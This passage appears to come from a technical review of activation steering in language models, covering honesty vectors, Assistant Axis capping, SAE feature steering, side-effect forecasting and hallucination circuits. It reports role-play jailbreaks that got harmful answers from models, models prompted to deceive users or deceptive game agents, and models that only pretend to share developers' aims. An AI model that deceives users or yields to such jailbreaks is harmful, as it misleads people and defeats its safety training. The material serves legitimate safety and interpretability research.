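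Lu and colleagues found that capping had to cover several neighbouring layers to be useful. One likely reason is that later blocks can restore what an edit at a single layer removes. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) adds a separate vector at every layer. These vectors add up in the residual stream, so each one has to be small. In *The Agent Knew*, steering at all layers wrecked the agents' reports once the strength passed 8.

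An editor can change activations at every token, including those in the prompt, or only at the tokens the model generates. Changing the prompt's activations also alters how the model processes the question. Lu and colleagues capped activations at every token, and Jørgensen and Hansen clamped them at every token, including the special one that marks the start of the text.

The strength of an edit needs a unit because the typical length of the stream's activations differs between layers and between models. In the example, h has a length of about 3.7, so 5v is longer than the activation it is added to. Lu and colleagues state strength as a multiple of the stream's average length at that layer. Herbster and colleagues state it as a multiple of the difference between the average honest and dishonest activations, so a strength of 1 moves an average dishonest activation to the honest average. Either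 unit lets another team reproduce the edit. The editor then has to choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another, because the best of twenty settings will look good partly by luck.

A stronger push doesn't always give more of the same effect. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Unsteered, it said that Alibaba had developed it. When pushed away from its usual character, it said it was born in São Paulo, and with a harder push it produced cryptic lines about freedom. In a more extreme case, Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each work for their own task but steer for an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt set out to find such vectors, so we can't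 infer from the result how often ordinary ones behave this way. Still, an editor can't test a vector at one strength and infer its effects at others, or test two vectors separately and assume that their effects combine.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

Fixed addition pushes a token that is already on the right side of the line as hard as one that isn't. Conditional steering checks first. Herbster and colleagues' linear classifier provides a boundary, m, on the projection p = h · v. Tokens at or above m are left alone. For tokens below it, they propose two corrections:

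to a target: h′ = h + (s − p) v

to the mirror image: h′ = h + 2a(m − p) v

The target s is the average honest projection plus an adjustable number of standard deviations. With a = 1, the second formula reflects the activation across the boundary.

*Four Bridges* (2026), a study of deception in a multi-agent game, reports the actual values for the honesty vector at layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B. Honest responses have an average projection of 2.617 with a standard deviation of 0.549, dishonest ones average −2.762, and the boundary is almost exactly zero. One unit of fixed addition therefore adds 5.379. Here is what each method would do to three tokens, with the target set at the honest average:

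| Projection before | Fixed addition | To the target | To the mirror image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2.0 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| −0.1 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The bottom row shows why fixed addition does damage. It raises an already honest token to 7.4, more than eight standard deviations above the honest average. That standard deviation comes from whole-response averages, and single tokens vary more, so the true excess is smaller, but the push is still unnecessary. In the middle row, the target method moves a token that just misses the boundary a long way, while the mirror method barely moves it.

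Herbster and colleagues used system prompts to instruct Llama 3.3 70B to deceive users, and had another model score its honesty from 0 to 100. At their best settings, all three methods raised honesty to between 62 and 77 and kept the text coherent. Their side effects differed more. Fixed addition lowered the model's scores on three general benchmarks and caused the most repetition in long conversations, while the mirror method did the least harm.

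The target method reduced Llama's general abilities when used to steer for honesty, but not Qwen's. In Llama, the activations for ordinary requests unrelated to honesty fall near or below the boundary, so the method kept correcting tokens that didn't need it. Before relying on the method, an editor should therefore run everyday requests through the model and count how often they trigger a correction.

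The honesty vector also worked in settings the researchers hadn't built it for. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models say what they believe under pressure to lie, the target method raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and the mirror method raised it to 75.5%. In a version of the game Among Us, where two impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with the mirror method. The same vector also worked on a copy of Llama that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made less honest, where the target method raised the MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%. A developer could therefore keep a vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on later ones, at least after fine-tuning of this kind. These results concern honesty, and the section on hallucination covers the separate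 problem of whether a model knows the truth.

The direction used to decide when to steer can also differ from the one used to steer. In *The Agent Knew*, the classifier that was useless for steering still predicts lies. When it predicts one, the researchers steer along a separate honesty direction or apply another remedy, such as checking the agent's report against the log of its actions.

Conditional steering can even be written into the weights. In autumn 2026 a widely read blog post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by writing a program that changed some of its MLP weights, with no training. The post presented this as a new way of programming networks. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to steering along a fixed direction v, with a strength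 that varies in proportion to a reading of the current activations. If x is the list of neuron activations in an MLP and W is the matrix that converts them into its output, adding the product v uᵀ to W changes the output from Wx to

Wx + (u · x) v

so the vector u senses how much of a push to apply. The small model often got stuck in loops, and Astra built v from short made-up texts with and without repetition. Wang and colleagues found that these worked substantially better than the model's own outputs, and that training u improved the edit further.

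### Capping along the Assistant Axis

The largest test of capping so far uses the direction that Lu and colleagues built from 275 roles. They first used it to monitor conversations. In simulated chats about coding or writing, models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis. They drifted away from it in chats that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed the model about its own nature. In one conversation, Qwen told a user whose family was worried about them, "You're touching the edges of something real." The further a model had drifted, the more likely it was to answer a harmful question afterwards, with a moderate correlation of between 0.39 and 0.52.

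A user can cause the same movement deliberately with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training) that tells the model to play a character who would comply. With the jailbreaks Lu and colleagues tested, models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak.

Their remedy is a floor, t, under the projection:

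h′ = h − min(h · v − t, 0) v

Among the four floors and many ranges of layers tested in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, the best compromise set the floor at the 25th percentile of a large set of recorded responses, roughly the level of an average ordinary answer. This setting cut harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In a replay of the conversation with the worried family, the capped model hedged and stopped encouraging the user's theories.

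The researchers chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report results on, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a fresh set. Even a 60% cut leaves about a quarter to a third of these jailbreaks working, because the starting rate was so high. The models tested were well short of the frontier, and none used extended reasoning.

A floor measured in one language doesn't suit the others. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the axis for Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, while two independent English versions had a similarity of 0.969. English was the only language in which the model's ordinary answers lay above the English floor. In the other 30, the cap would alter ordinary answers, especially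 in languages with little text on the web. The study measured only where the activations lie, so we don't know how much worse a capped answer in Swahili would be.

The direction transferred across languages better than the floor did. Yoo and colleagues added it in nine languages while using a role-play jailbreak. Steering towards the Assistant end cut the rate of clearly harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%, and using the English axis instead of the language's own made a difference of only about two percentage points. Someone deploying a cap in several languages could probably keep the English direction, but would need a separate floor for each language.

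The axis represents the Assistant's character as a single quantity. The section on training covers persona vectors, which do the same for individual traits such as sycophancy.

### Which directions steer best

The methods described so far start from labelled examples. Researchers hoped SAEs would be more convenient, because an editor could look up a concept such as "Golden Gate Bridge" in a ready-made dictionary and turn it up. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with the alternatives in *AXBENCH*. They took lists of 500 concepts from the labels of published SAEs for two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the methods that needed training used 72 responses containing it, written by another model, and 72 without it. The researchers then used each method to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions, and a judge scored the answers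 on the zero-to-two scale described earlier. For every concept, they chose the strength of the edit using five instructions and tested it on five others.

Prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. The only steering method competitive with them was a new one that trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the example responses more likely. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than a plain difference of means, even though the concepts came from the SAEs' own labels and each should therefore have had its own feature.

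The labels were part of the problem. They describe what activates a feature, and Arad and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to how it affects the output. Discarding features with little effect on the output narrowed the gap with prompting but didn't close it.

Jørgensen and Hansen's reply of May 2026 is subtitled "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". They replaced the labels with the subject tags, such as "baseball", that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange give their own posts. For each tag, they looked for an SAE feature of Gemma 2 9B that was active on posts with that tag and inactive on the rest. They used Arad and colleagues' score to discard features with a weak effect on the output, and kept the 50 best matches of feature and tag. They then clamped each feature at strengths from 100 to 575 and chose a separate strength for each,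 again testing on instructions they hadn't used for the choice.

With these changes, SAE features came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, but still didn't match prompting. The comparison also favours SAEs more than the original did, because keeping only the best 50 matches selects which concepts are tested as well as which features are used. AxBench required an answer for every concept on its list, as a user with a particular need would. The reply shows that some SAE features steer well and that labelled data can find them. But an editor who has labelled data can also get a steering direction by subtracting one mean activation from another, without training an SAE.

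The model's own MLP neurons may offer the convenience expected of SAEs, since each neuron already adds its own output vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors for steering, with no training and no labelled examples. They or an AI agent chose the neurons using the texts that activate them, automatic descriptions, and the words that each output vector makes the model more likely to produce. In the open models they tested, the neuron vectors steered about as well as trained methods, but the neurons were usually worse at detection than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

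Researchers had largely given up on neurons because a single one responds to unrelated things. In the companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead examine what a neuron adds to the model's activations. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", though its automatic description doesn't mention the name. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so someone editing the model can use it outside the neuron's own layer. The vector's sign needs checking, because the "John" neuron has negative activations when it adds the name, and so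 adds the reverse of its output weights. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) independently conclude that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will be active.

Choosing which neuron to change is still the hard part. The makers of the *Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned demonstration site, skipped that choice. They pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model who it was each time. They started with a push 1.25 times the stream's typical length and reduced it if the reply was incoherent. About 4% of the replies named someone or something other than an AI, including a smallpox virus for one neuron in layer 7. That percentage is rough, because a language model sorted the replies and nobody has checked its labels. The pushes were enormous,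 and the results show that a fluent, striking reply from a steered neuron is weak evidence about what the neuron normally does.

### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting is still the better tool for getting a concept into a model's answers. It won on AxBench and still beat the improved SAE features 16 months later. Both studies used ordinary prompts that GPT-4o-mini wrote automatically. Jørgensen and Hansen object that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train models to follow instructions. That training explains the result, but it doesn't make prompting less useful to someone who only wants the behaviour. Both studies used Gemma 2, a family of small models from 2024. Newer models probably follow instructions more reliably, which would help prompting further.

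Herbster and colleagues dispute the wider conclusion that steering is weak. They attribute much of the gap to poor training data and badly chosen layers, and their honesty vector reduced lying on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% in an earlier study. However, they tested something different from AxBench. Their system prompt told the model to lie, and the target for steering was the model's score under an honest prompt. Their results show that steering can overcome a bad prompt. Lu and colleagues likewise compare capped models with uncapped ones, so we don't know whether a carefully written system prompt would have stopped as many jailbreaks.

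The case for steering is strongest when the person responsible for a model can't rely on it to follow instructions, for example because an attacker controls part of the text or because the model has learned to ignore what it is told. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* says that prompting takes very little effort and works well, but that one shouldn't expect it to work every time on a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Steering doesn't require the model's cooperation, but it does require access to the activations, which customers don't have when they use a closed model through its developer's ordinary interface.

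Developers can combine a good prompt with a conditional edit that does nothing until an activation crosses the boundary, provided that someone has checked the boundary on ordinary requests in every language the model supports.

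## Checking what else an edit changes

Testing a steered model on everyday requests reveals only the side effects that those requests trigger. A team that makes a model more concise might check its accuracy and never notice that it now asks fewer clarifying questions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects systematically by steering three open models towards one behaviour at a time and scoring the answers on 67 behaviours.

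### The cross-effect matrix

The list includes asking clarifying questions, showing empathy, avoiding new libraries in code and refusing borderline requests. The researchers built a vector for each behaviour by subtracting mean activations, using about 50 pairs of prompts. They steered only with vectors that reliably moved the target behaviour in the intended direction: 52 in Gemma 3 4B, 52 in Gemma 3 12B and 47 in Qwen2.5 7B.

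Every vector was tested on the same 96 prompts, 16 from each of six kinds, such as coding problems, messages from upset customers and borderline-harmful requests. The prompts had to vary because a vector can change a behaviour only where that behaviour might appear. Requests to fix a bug, for example, rarely call for empathy, so they would reveal little about a vector's effect on it.

Each vector had its own range of strengths, from a push against the behaviour to an equally strong push towards it. The researchers capped the range where the text stopped being coherent, meaning that perplexity (how improbable the text is under the unsteered model) rose by more than 20% or the text became too repetitive. The model answered each prompt four times at each of five evenly spaced strengths within the range. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from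 1 to 4. Each steered model produced about 128,000 answers.

To measure how steering behaviour i affects behaviour j, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for each prompt and averaged the slopes. If M_ij is the average slope and w_i is the width of the range of strengths, the side effect is

Δ_ij = w_i × M_ij

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the empathy score rises steadily from 1.8 to 2.6. The slope is 0.2 and the width is 4, so Δ is 0.8. An editor who starts from the unsteered model and pushes in one direction covers half that range and should expect about half that change.

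The cross-effect matrix has a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Here is part of it for Gemma 3 4B, where "initiative" means offering suggestions that the user didn't ask for. A dash marks a pair that is not among the model's nine strongest side effects.

| Steered towards | Change in initiative | Change in use of examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal answers | −0.90 | −0.92 |
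| Initiative | (the target) | +0.91 |
| Explaining policies clearly | +1.09 | — |
| Resolving the user's problem | — | +1.04 |

Side effects were statistically significant for 33% of the tested pairs in Gemma 3 4B and about 50% in the other two models, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, about twice the smallest the study could detect. In a small control test, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. In Gemma 3 4B, steering the model's initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering its detection of harmful intent affected nine.

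One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Many vectors make answers more elaborate or more terse, so initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching rise and fall together. Checking for this pattern would catch many side effects, but about half of the significant ones barely changed when the researchers removed the pattern from the data.

### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

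A check that takes less compute is to compare steering vectors before using them, on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is the same whichever vector comes first, but side effects can depend on which vector is used to steer. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both cases, so it gets one of them wrong.

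When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fitting, and the best of several variants explained 23%. Low similarity to the refusal direction also did not guarantee that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast follows the push through the network:

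forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering direction for behaviour i. W is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and r_j is the direction of a probe for behaviour j at that later layer. The researchers fitted W and the probes on one or two thousand ordinary answers, without steering the model. Because the formula uses a steering direction for one behaviour and a probe for the other, swapping the behaviours gives a different forecast.

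For example, let v_i be (1, 0) and r_j be (0.4, −0.3). Their dot product is +0.4, which suggests that behaviour j will increase. But if W turns v_i into (0.5, 2), the forecast is 0.5 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = −0.4, so behaviour j should decrease.

The researchers flagged the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects. The forecast got the direction of the effect right for 68% to 78% of them, depending on the model, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. However, plain cosine similarity was right for 66% to 75% of the pairs it flagged, and a matched comparison found no reliable difference between the methods. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

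Testing only the flagged pairs would have caught just 18% to 23% of the largest measured side effects. A behaviour's average sensitivity to other vectors better predicted how much it would change. A team with past measurements should therefore start by testing the behaviours that usually change, and use the forecast to predict the direction of each change.

All of these results depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model's scores mostly matched them, but when a human rater scored 15 of the behaviours, the first model's scores matched the human's closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four.

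### Predicting which SAE features steer cleanly

An editor who steers with SAE features has many to choose from and may be able to pick one with fewer side effects. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tested this on 300 features in each of four models, from the 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added each feature's direction to the residual stream and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how closely the change in next-token scores on each text matches the average change across texts, measured by cosine similarity. Collateral is the number of SAE features in later layers that change by more than a set amount, divided by the size of the change in next-token scores.

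Duan then tried to predict both from properties that can be measured without steering, including how crowded a feature's direction is by its neighbours, which features are active with it, and how widely it affects the next-token scores. These predictions had a higher rank correlation with the measured results than those based on how often a feature is active, by 0.19 to 0.45 depending on the model.

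In Llama, the features that Duan predicted would be clean had about a quarter less collateral on new texts than those predicted to be messy (an average of 0.209 against 0.281). Their stability was no better (0.220 against 0.212), so even the "clean" features changed the next-token scores in very different ways from one text to another. Choosing the features predicted to be clean improved both measures in GPT-2 small, but only stability in Pythia. In Gemma 2 2B, it slightly improved collateral but not stability.

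The best predictor also differed between models, so an editor would have to measure some features in each new model before screening the rest. These groups each contained only 25 to 32 features. Collateral also counts changes in features, which may not affect the model's behaviour.

### Why side effects arise

Many side effects start with overlapping features, like "California" and "wine" in the earlier example. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, point out that features are also unevenly spread, so a push towards a crowded region disturbs many at once. They measure the damage from changing an activation h to h′ as

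D = average of (x · (h′ − h))²

where x stands for activations from ordinary text. Suppose these have an average squared value of 9 along one axis and 1 along another. A push of length 2 then gives a D of 36 along the busy axis but only 4 along the quiet one. When the researchers steered Qwen2.5 14B at various strengths, accuracy fell almost in step with D on six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Part of that agreement is unsurprising, because a stronger push both raises D and does more harm.

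A push can also take activations outside their normal range. Adding 5v to the activation (3, 1, 2) in the previous section gave (6, 5, 2) and increased its length from 3.7 to 8.1. The model rescales the stream to a roughly standard length before each attention block and MLP, so everything the edit didn't change reaches the next block at less than half its former strength. For example, the third number is still 2 after the edit, but it falls from 0.53 of the total length to 0.25.

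Later layers can also counteract an edit, as the backup heads described earlier do. Researchers call this self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is already there before anyone edits the model. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed the signal from those neurons by degrees and measured how much later components contributed to the correct answer:

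contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 in an ordinary run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when their signal is reversed. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on those neurons. Suppose a later neuron has own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5. It contributes −2 in an ordinary run, −0.5 when the signal is gone and +1 when it is reversed. The later neuron follows the same rule throughout, opposing the signal less as the signal gets weaker, although this looks like a backup switching on.

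Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 fitted such a line. Of these, 52 had a negative γ, so they opposed the signal, and the other 16 reinforced it. The researchers picked components whose output weights favour words about truth, so the balance may differ in other tasks. An earlier study concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause, and a result from one task doesn't settle whether it has one.

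When other components compensate for an edit, they hide part of its effect, so an editor may strengthen the edit and cause more side effects elsewhere. It is better to look for the components that counteract the edit. Ahmad and colleagues found that components tended to respond more strongly when their input weights more closely matched the edited neuron's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82.

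### Models that return to their original course

A steered model may also show the intended effect at first and then abandon it. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering them with unrelated SAE features. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model started explaining probability through standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible answer. The steering was still on, and the new answer included a stray reference to a law of optics.

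Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. The rate was below 1% in the four smaller models, and no model restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. The study counted only explicit restarts, so it would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment. Recovery was most common at moderate steering strengths, because stronger steering made the text repetitive.

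Much of this self-correction is an ordinary reaction to off-topic text. When the researchers gave an unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, more often than the steered model did. But once the steered model had corrected itself, it stayed on topic better than it did when the researchers gave it an on-topic opening of the same length. They also found 26 features associated with correction. Setting these to zero cut successful recoveries only from 3.8% to 2.8%, so most of the behaviour must depend on something else.

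Resistance could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo a useful edit. Instructions can strengthen this resistance. When the researchers added a line to each question telling Llama to stop and get back on track if it went off topic, the share of responses in which it restarted rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. An editor should therefore test steering with the instructions the model will have in use. The tests should cover complete answers, because an effect seen in the opening sentences may later disappear. Written reasoning gives a model more chances to recover. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step, including its activations, rarely affected the final answer, because the model could recover it from other steps.

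### Replacing the layer that receives the push

Steering can weaken a model's safety behaviour even while it improves the behaviour it targets. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this with supervised transcoder replacement, a four-step method that retrains the part of the model being steered.

1. Replace the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder.
2. Train the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector. The training rewards the target behaviour when steering is on, and penalises changes to a set of protected answers. It also penalises any change from the original model when steering is off.
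3. Freeze the transcoder and discard the temporary vector.
4. Build an ordinary steering vector from the transcoder's features, using any standard method.

The researchers steered three models towards accepting correction from people. The protected answers were each original model's responses to harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests from three other datasets that each model complied with when steered with a vector trained only on the target behaviour.

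| Model | Original, unsteered | Original, steered | With the transcoder, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 11.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.2 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.9 | 35.0 | 12.9 |

With the transcoder, the models' preference for accepting correction, which was the target behaviour, was almost unchanged in Gemma 3 4B (79.6%, against 79.7% without it) and higher in the other two models. Harmful answers fell by 24 to 32 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B but by only 3 to 7 in Llama (95% confidence intervals). Vectors built by subtracting mean activations also did less damage in all three models. In Llama, the transcoder had no clear benefit for a third kind of vector, which already includes its own safety protection.

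The transcoder also changes the model slightly when nobody is steering it. In Gemma 3 12B, it raised the unsteered preference for accepting correction from 73.2% to 78.2%, so part of the apparent benefit of steering came from adding the transcoder. The protection covers only what the team included in training. An editor who wanted to preserve empathy or careful coding would need examples of those too, and the cross-effect matrix shows that the list could be long.

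### A test protocol

Whoever tests an edit should write down its target, its strength and the largest acceptable loss on each protected behaviour before seeing any results. The protected behaviours should include ones closely related to the target as well as general skills.

1. **Run the baselines.** Compare the edited model with the unedited one and with the unedited one given a good prompt. If the edit inserts another network, also test that network with steering switched off.

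2. **Try random directions.** Apply several, with the same length, layer and type of operation as the real edit. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows why. After giving models artificial language impairments, the researchers tried to undo each one by removing its direction from the residual stream. Removing random directions undid most of the impairments too, by the study's measure, and removal also damaged the language of healthy models.

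3. **Test general capabilities, and count changes both ways.** Include knowledge, mathematics, coding and fluency. In *ChainSearch* (2026), a study of steering on number puzzles, stronger pushes often changed more results, some for the better and some for the worse. If ten answers improve and ten get worse, the average stays the same although twenty answers have changed. Sample size matters as well. On 100 questions with accuracy near 80%, chance alone can move a score by about eight points either way, so a small test can't rule out a serious loss.

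4. **Measure many behaviours.** Start with the ones that usually move and those that a forecast flags. Correct for the number of comparisons, since testing 66 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold produces about three false alarms even if nothing has changed.

5. **Use new inputs.** Include other languages, long conversations, misleading context and deliberate attempts to get around the model's safety training. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered models to rely on a supplied passage when it contradicted what they had learned. In Llama 3.1 8B, a difference-of-means vector achieved this without lowering knowledge or mathematics scores, and the model answered questions without a passage about as well as before. But when the passage was on a related subject and didn't contain the answer, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. All five methods they tested had this problem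 in all four models.

6. **Repeat the tests after any change.** A new system prompt, strength or model version can alter the result. So can another edit, especially to the weights, where damage can build up.

Some results should stop a release whatever the average score:

| Result | What it means |
| --- | --- |
| Random directions work nearly as well | The effect comes from disturbing the model, and the chosen direction has little to do with it |
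| A prompt does the same job with fewer side effects | The edit adds risk for no benefit |
| The confidence interval for a protected behaviour includes a loss above the agreed limit | The test hasn't ruled out unacceptable damage, so it needs more data or a weaker edit |
| Refusals of dangerous requests weaken on any set of new inputs | Good results on standard requests don't make up for it |
| The effect fades during long answers, or reverses at a nearby strength | The editor can't predict what users will get |

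## Reducing hallucination by editing activations

A model that places the Golden Gate Bridge in Nevada may still have the right answer stored in its weights, in which case an edit that makes it use that knowledge could correct the mistake. If a model invents a designer for a footbridge that never appeared in its training data, it has no stored answer to retrieve, and the best an edit can do is make it say "I don't know". Both errors are hallucinations, and a test that only counts false statements scores a refusal the same as a correct answer.

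### Features for familiar names

Some features indicate whether a model recognises the thing it is being asked about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them by asking Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the names in between. They then scored each SAE feature at the last token of the name:

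separation = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. The researchers chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so it had to work for songs as well as for players. They found a matching feature for unknown names by reversing the subtraction. The "known" feature is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature is active on the made-up names "Wilson Brown" and "Turquoise Submarine".

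They then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names. Amplifying the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every time, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Random features did not make it decline almost every time. Amplifying the "known" feature made refusals slightly less common. In one example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without steering but invented an answer when steered. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were also large, about twice the typical length of the residual stream vector.

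These features affect fact retrieval as well as refusals. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to names the model has learned facts about. Amplifying the "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even for famous names.

Attribution graphs for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku show a similar mechanism in more detail. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group and the model outputs "basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the "known answer" features, so the model outputs an apology instead of an answer. When researchers amplified those features on the Batkin question, the model output a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

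The circuit can also fail in an unedited model. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep-learning researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because the model recognised the name, and they helped suppress the refusal. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. However, the same features help the model answer the question about Michael Jordan, so weakening them for every question would also prevent correct answers.

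A signal about the particular question would be more useful than one about the name. Ferrando and colleagues found a candidate feature in the chat version of an earlier model, Gemma 2B, by comparing activations just before right and wrong answers. It had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that it read higher on a randomly chosen wrong answer than on a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. At 0.73, a threshold low enough to catch most errors would also flag many correct answers.

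### The commit-abstain circuit

If models contain such signals, why do they still answer questions they can't answer? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. Their three benchmarks mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Just before the model writes its first token, they measure its commit-abstain margin:

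Δ = highest score of any token that begins an answer − highest score of any token that begins an abstention

If "The" scores 15 and "Insufficient" scores 12, Δ is 3, and the positive sign predicts that the model will answer. The sign of Δ matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

The margin Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the activations contain information about which questions to decline. But Δ still favoured answering for an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

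Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions, the margin is too:

Δ = κ + Σ v_k

Here v_k is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, and κ contains the few terms that come from neither. A positive v_k pushes the model towards answering. To find the components that matter, the researchers multiplied the output of every head and MLP by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained all the gates together to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two separate runs, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close them.

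Most gates moved in whichever direction they were pushed. Components whose gates stayed open when pushed to close are the committing part of the circuit, and those whose gates stayed closed when pushed to open are the abstaining part. Together they made up a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLPs. The committing components tend to come earlier. The push towards answering builds up through about the first 80% of the layers, and the abstaining components then push against it, often too weakly to change the outcome.

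An obvious edit is to amplify the abstaining components. The researchers multiplied the output of each group by moderate factors of up to 3, and the table shows the results. A false answer is a reply to an unanswerable question, and a false abstention is a refusal to answer an answerable one.

| Edit | False answers | False abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Amplify the committing components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
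| Amplify the abstaining components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Amplifying the abstaining components cut false answers by a third but raised false abstentions by almost as many percentage points as false answers fell. If half the questions are answerable, the share of wrong decisions falls only slightly, from 30.8% to 30.6%.

Amplifying the committing components much more strongly, by a factor of 10, almost eliminated false abstentions. But false answers stayed well above zero however much the researchers amplified the abstaining components, and a factor of 1,000 gave nearly the same result as a factor of 100. This limit comes from the rescaling step before each block. Suppose a component's output has length 1 and the rest of the stream has length 10. Multiplying the output by 100 makes it ten times longer than the rest. After rescaling, the next block receives little besides the output's direction,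 so multiplying by 1,000 instead changes almost nothing.

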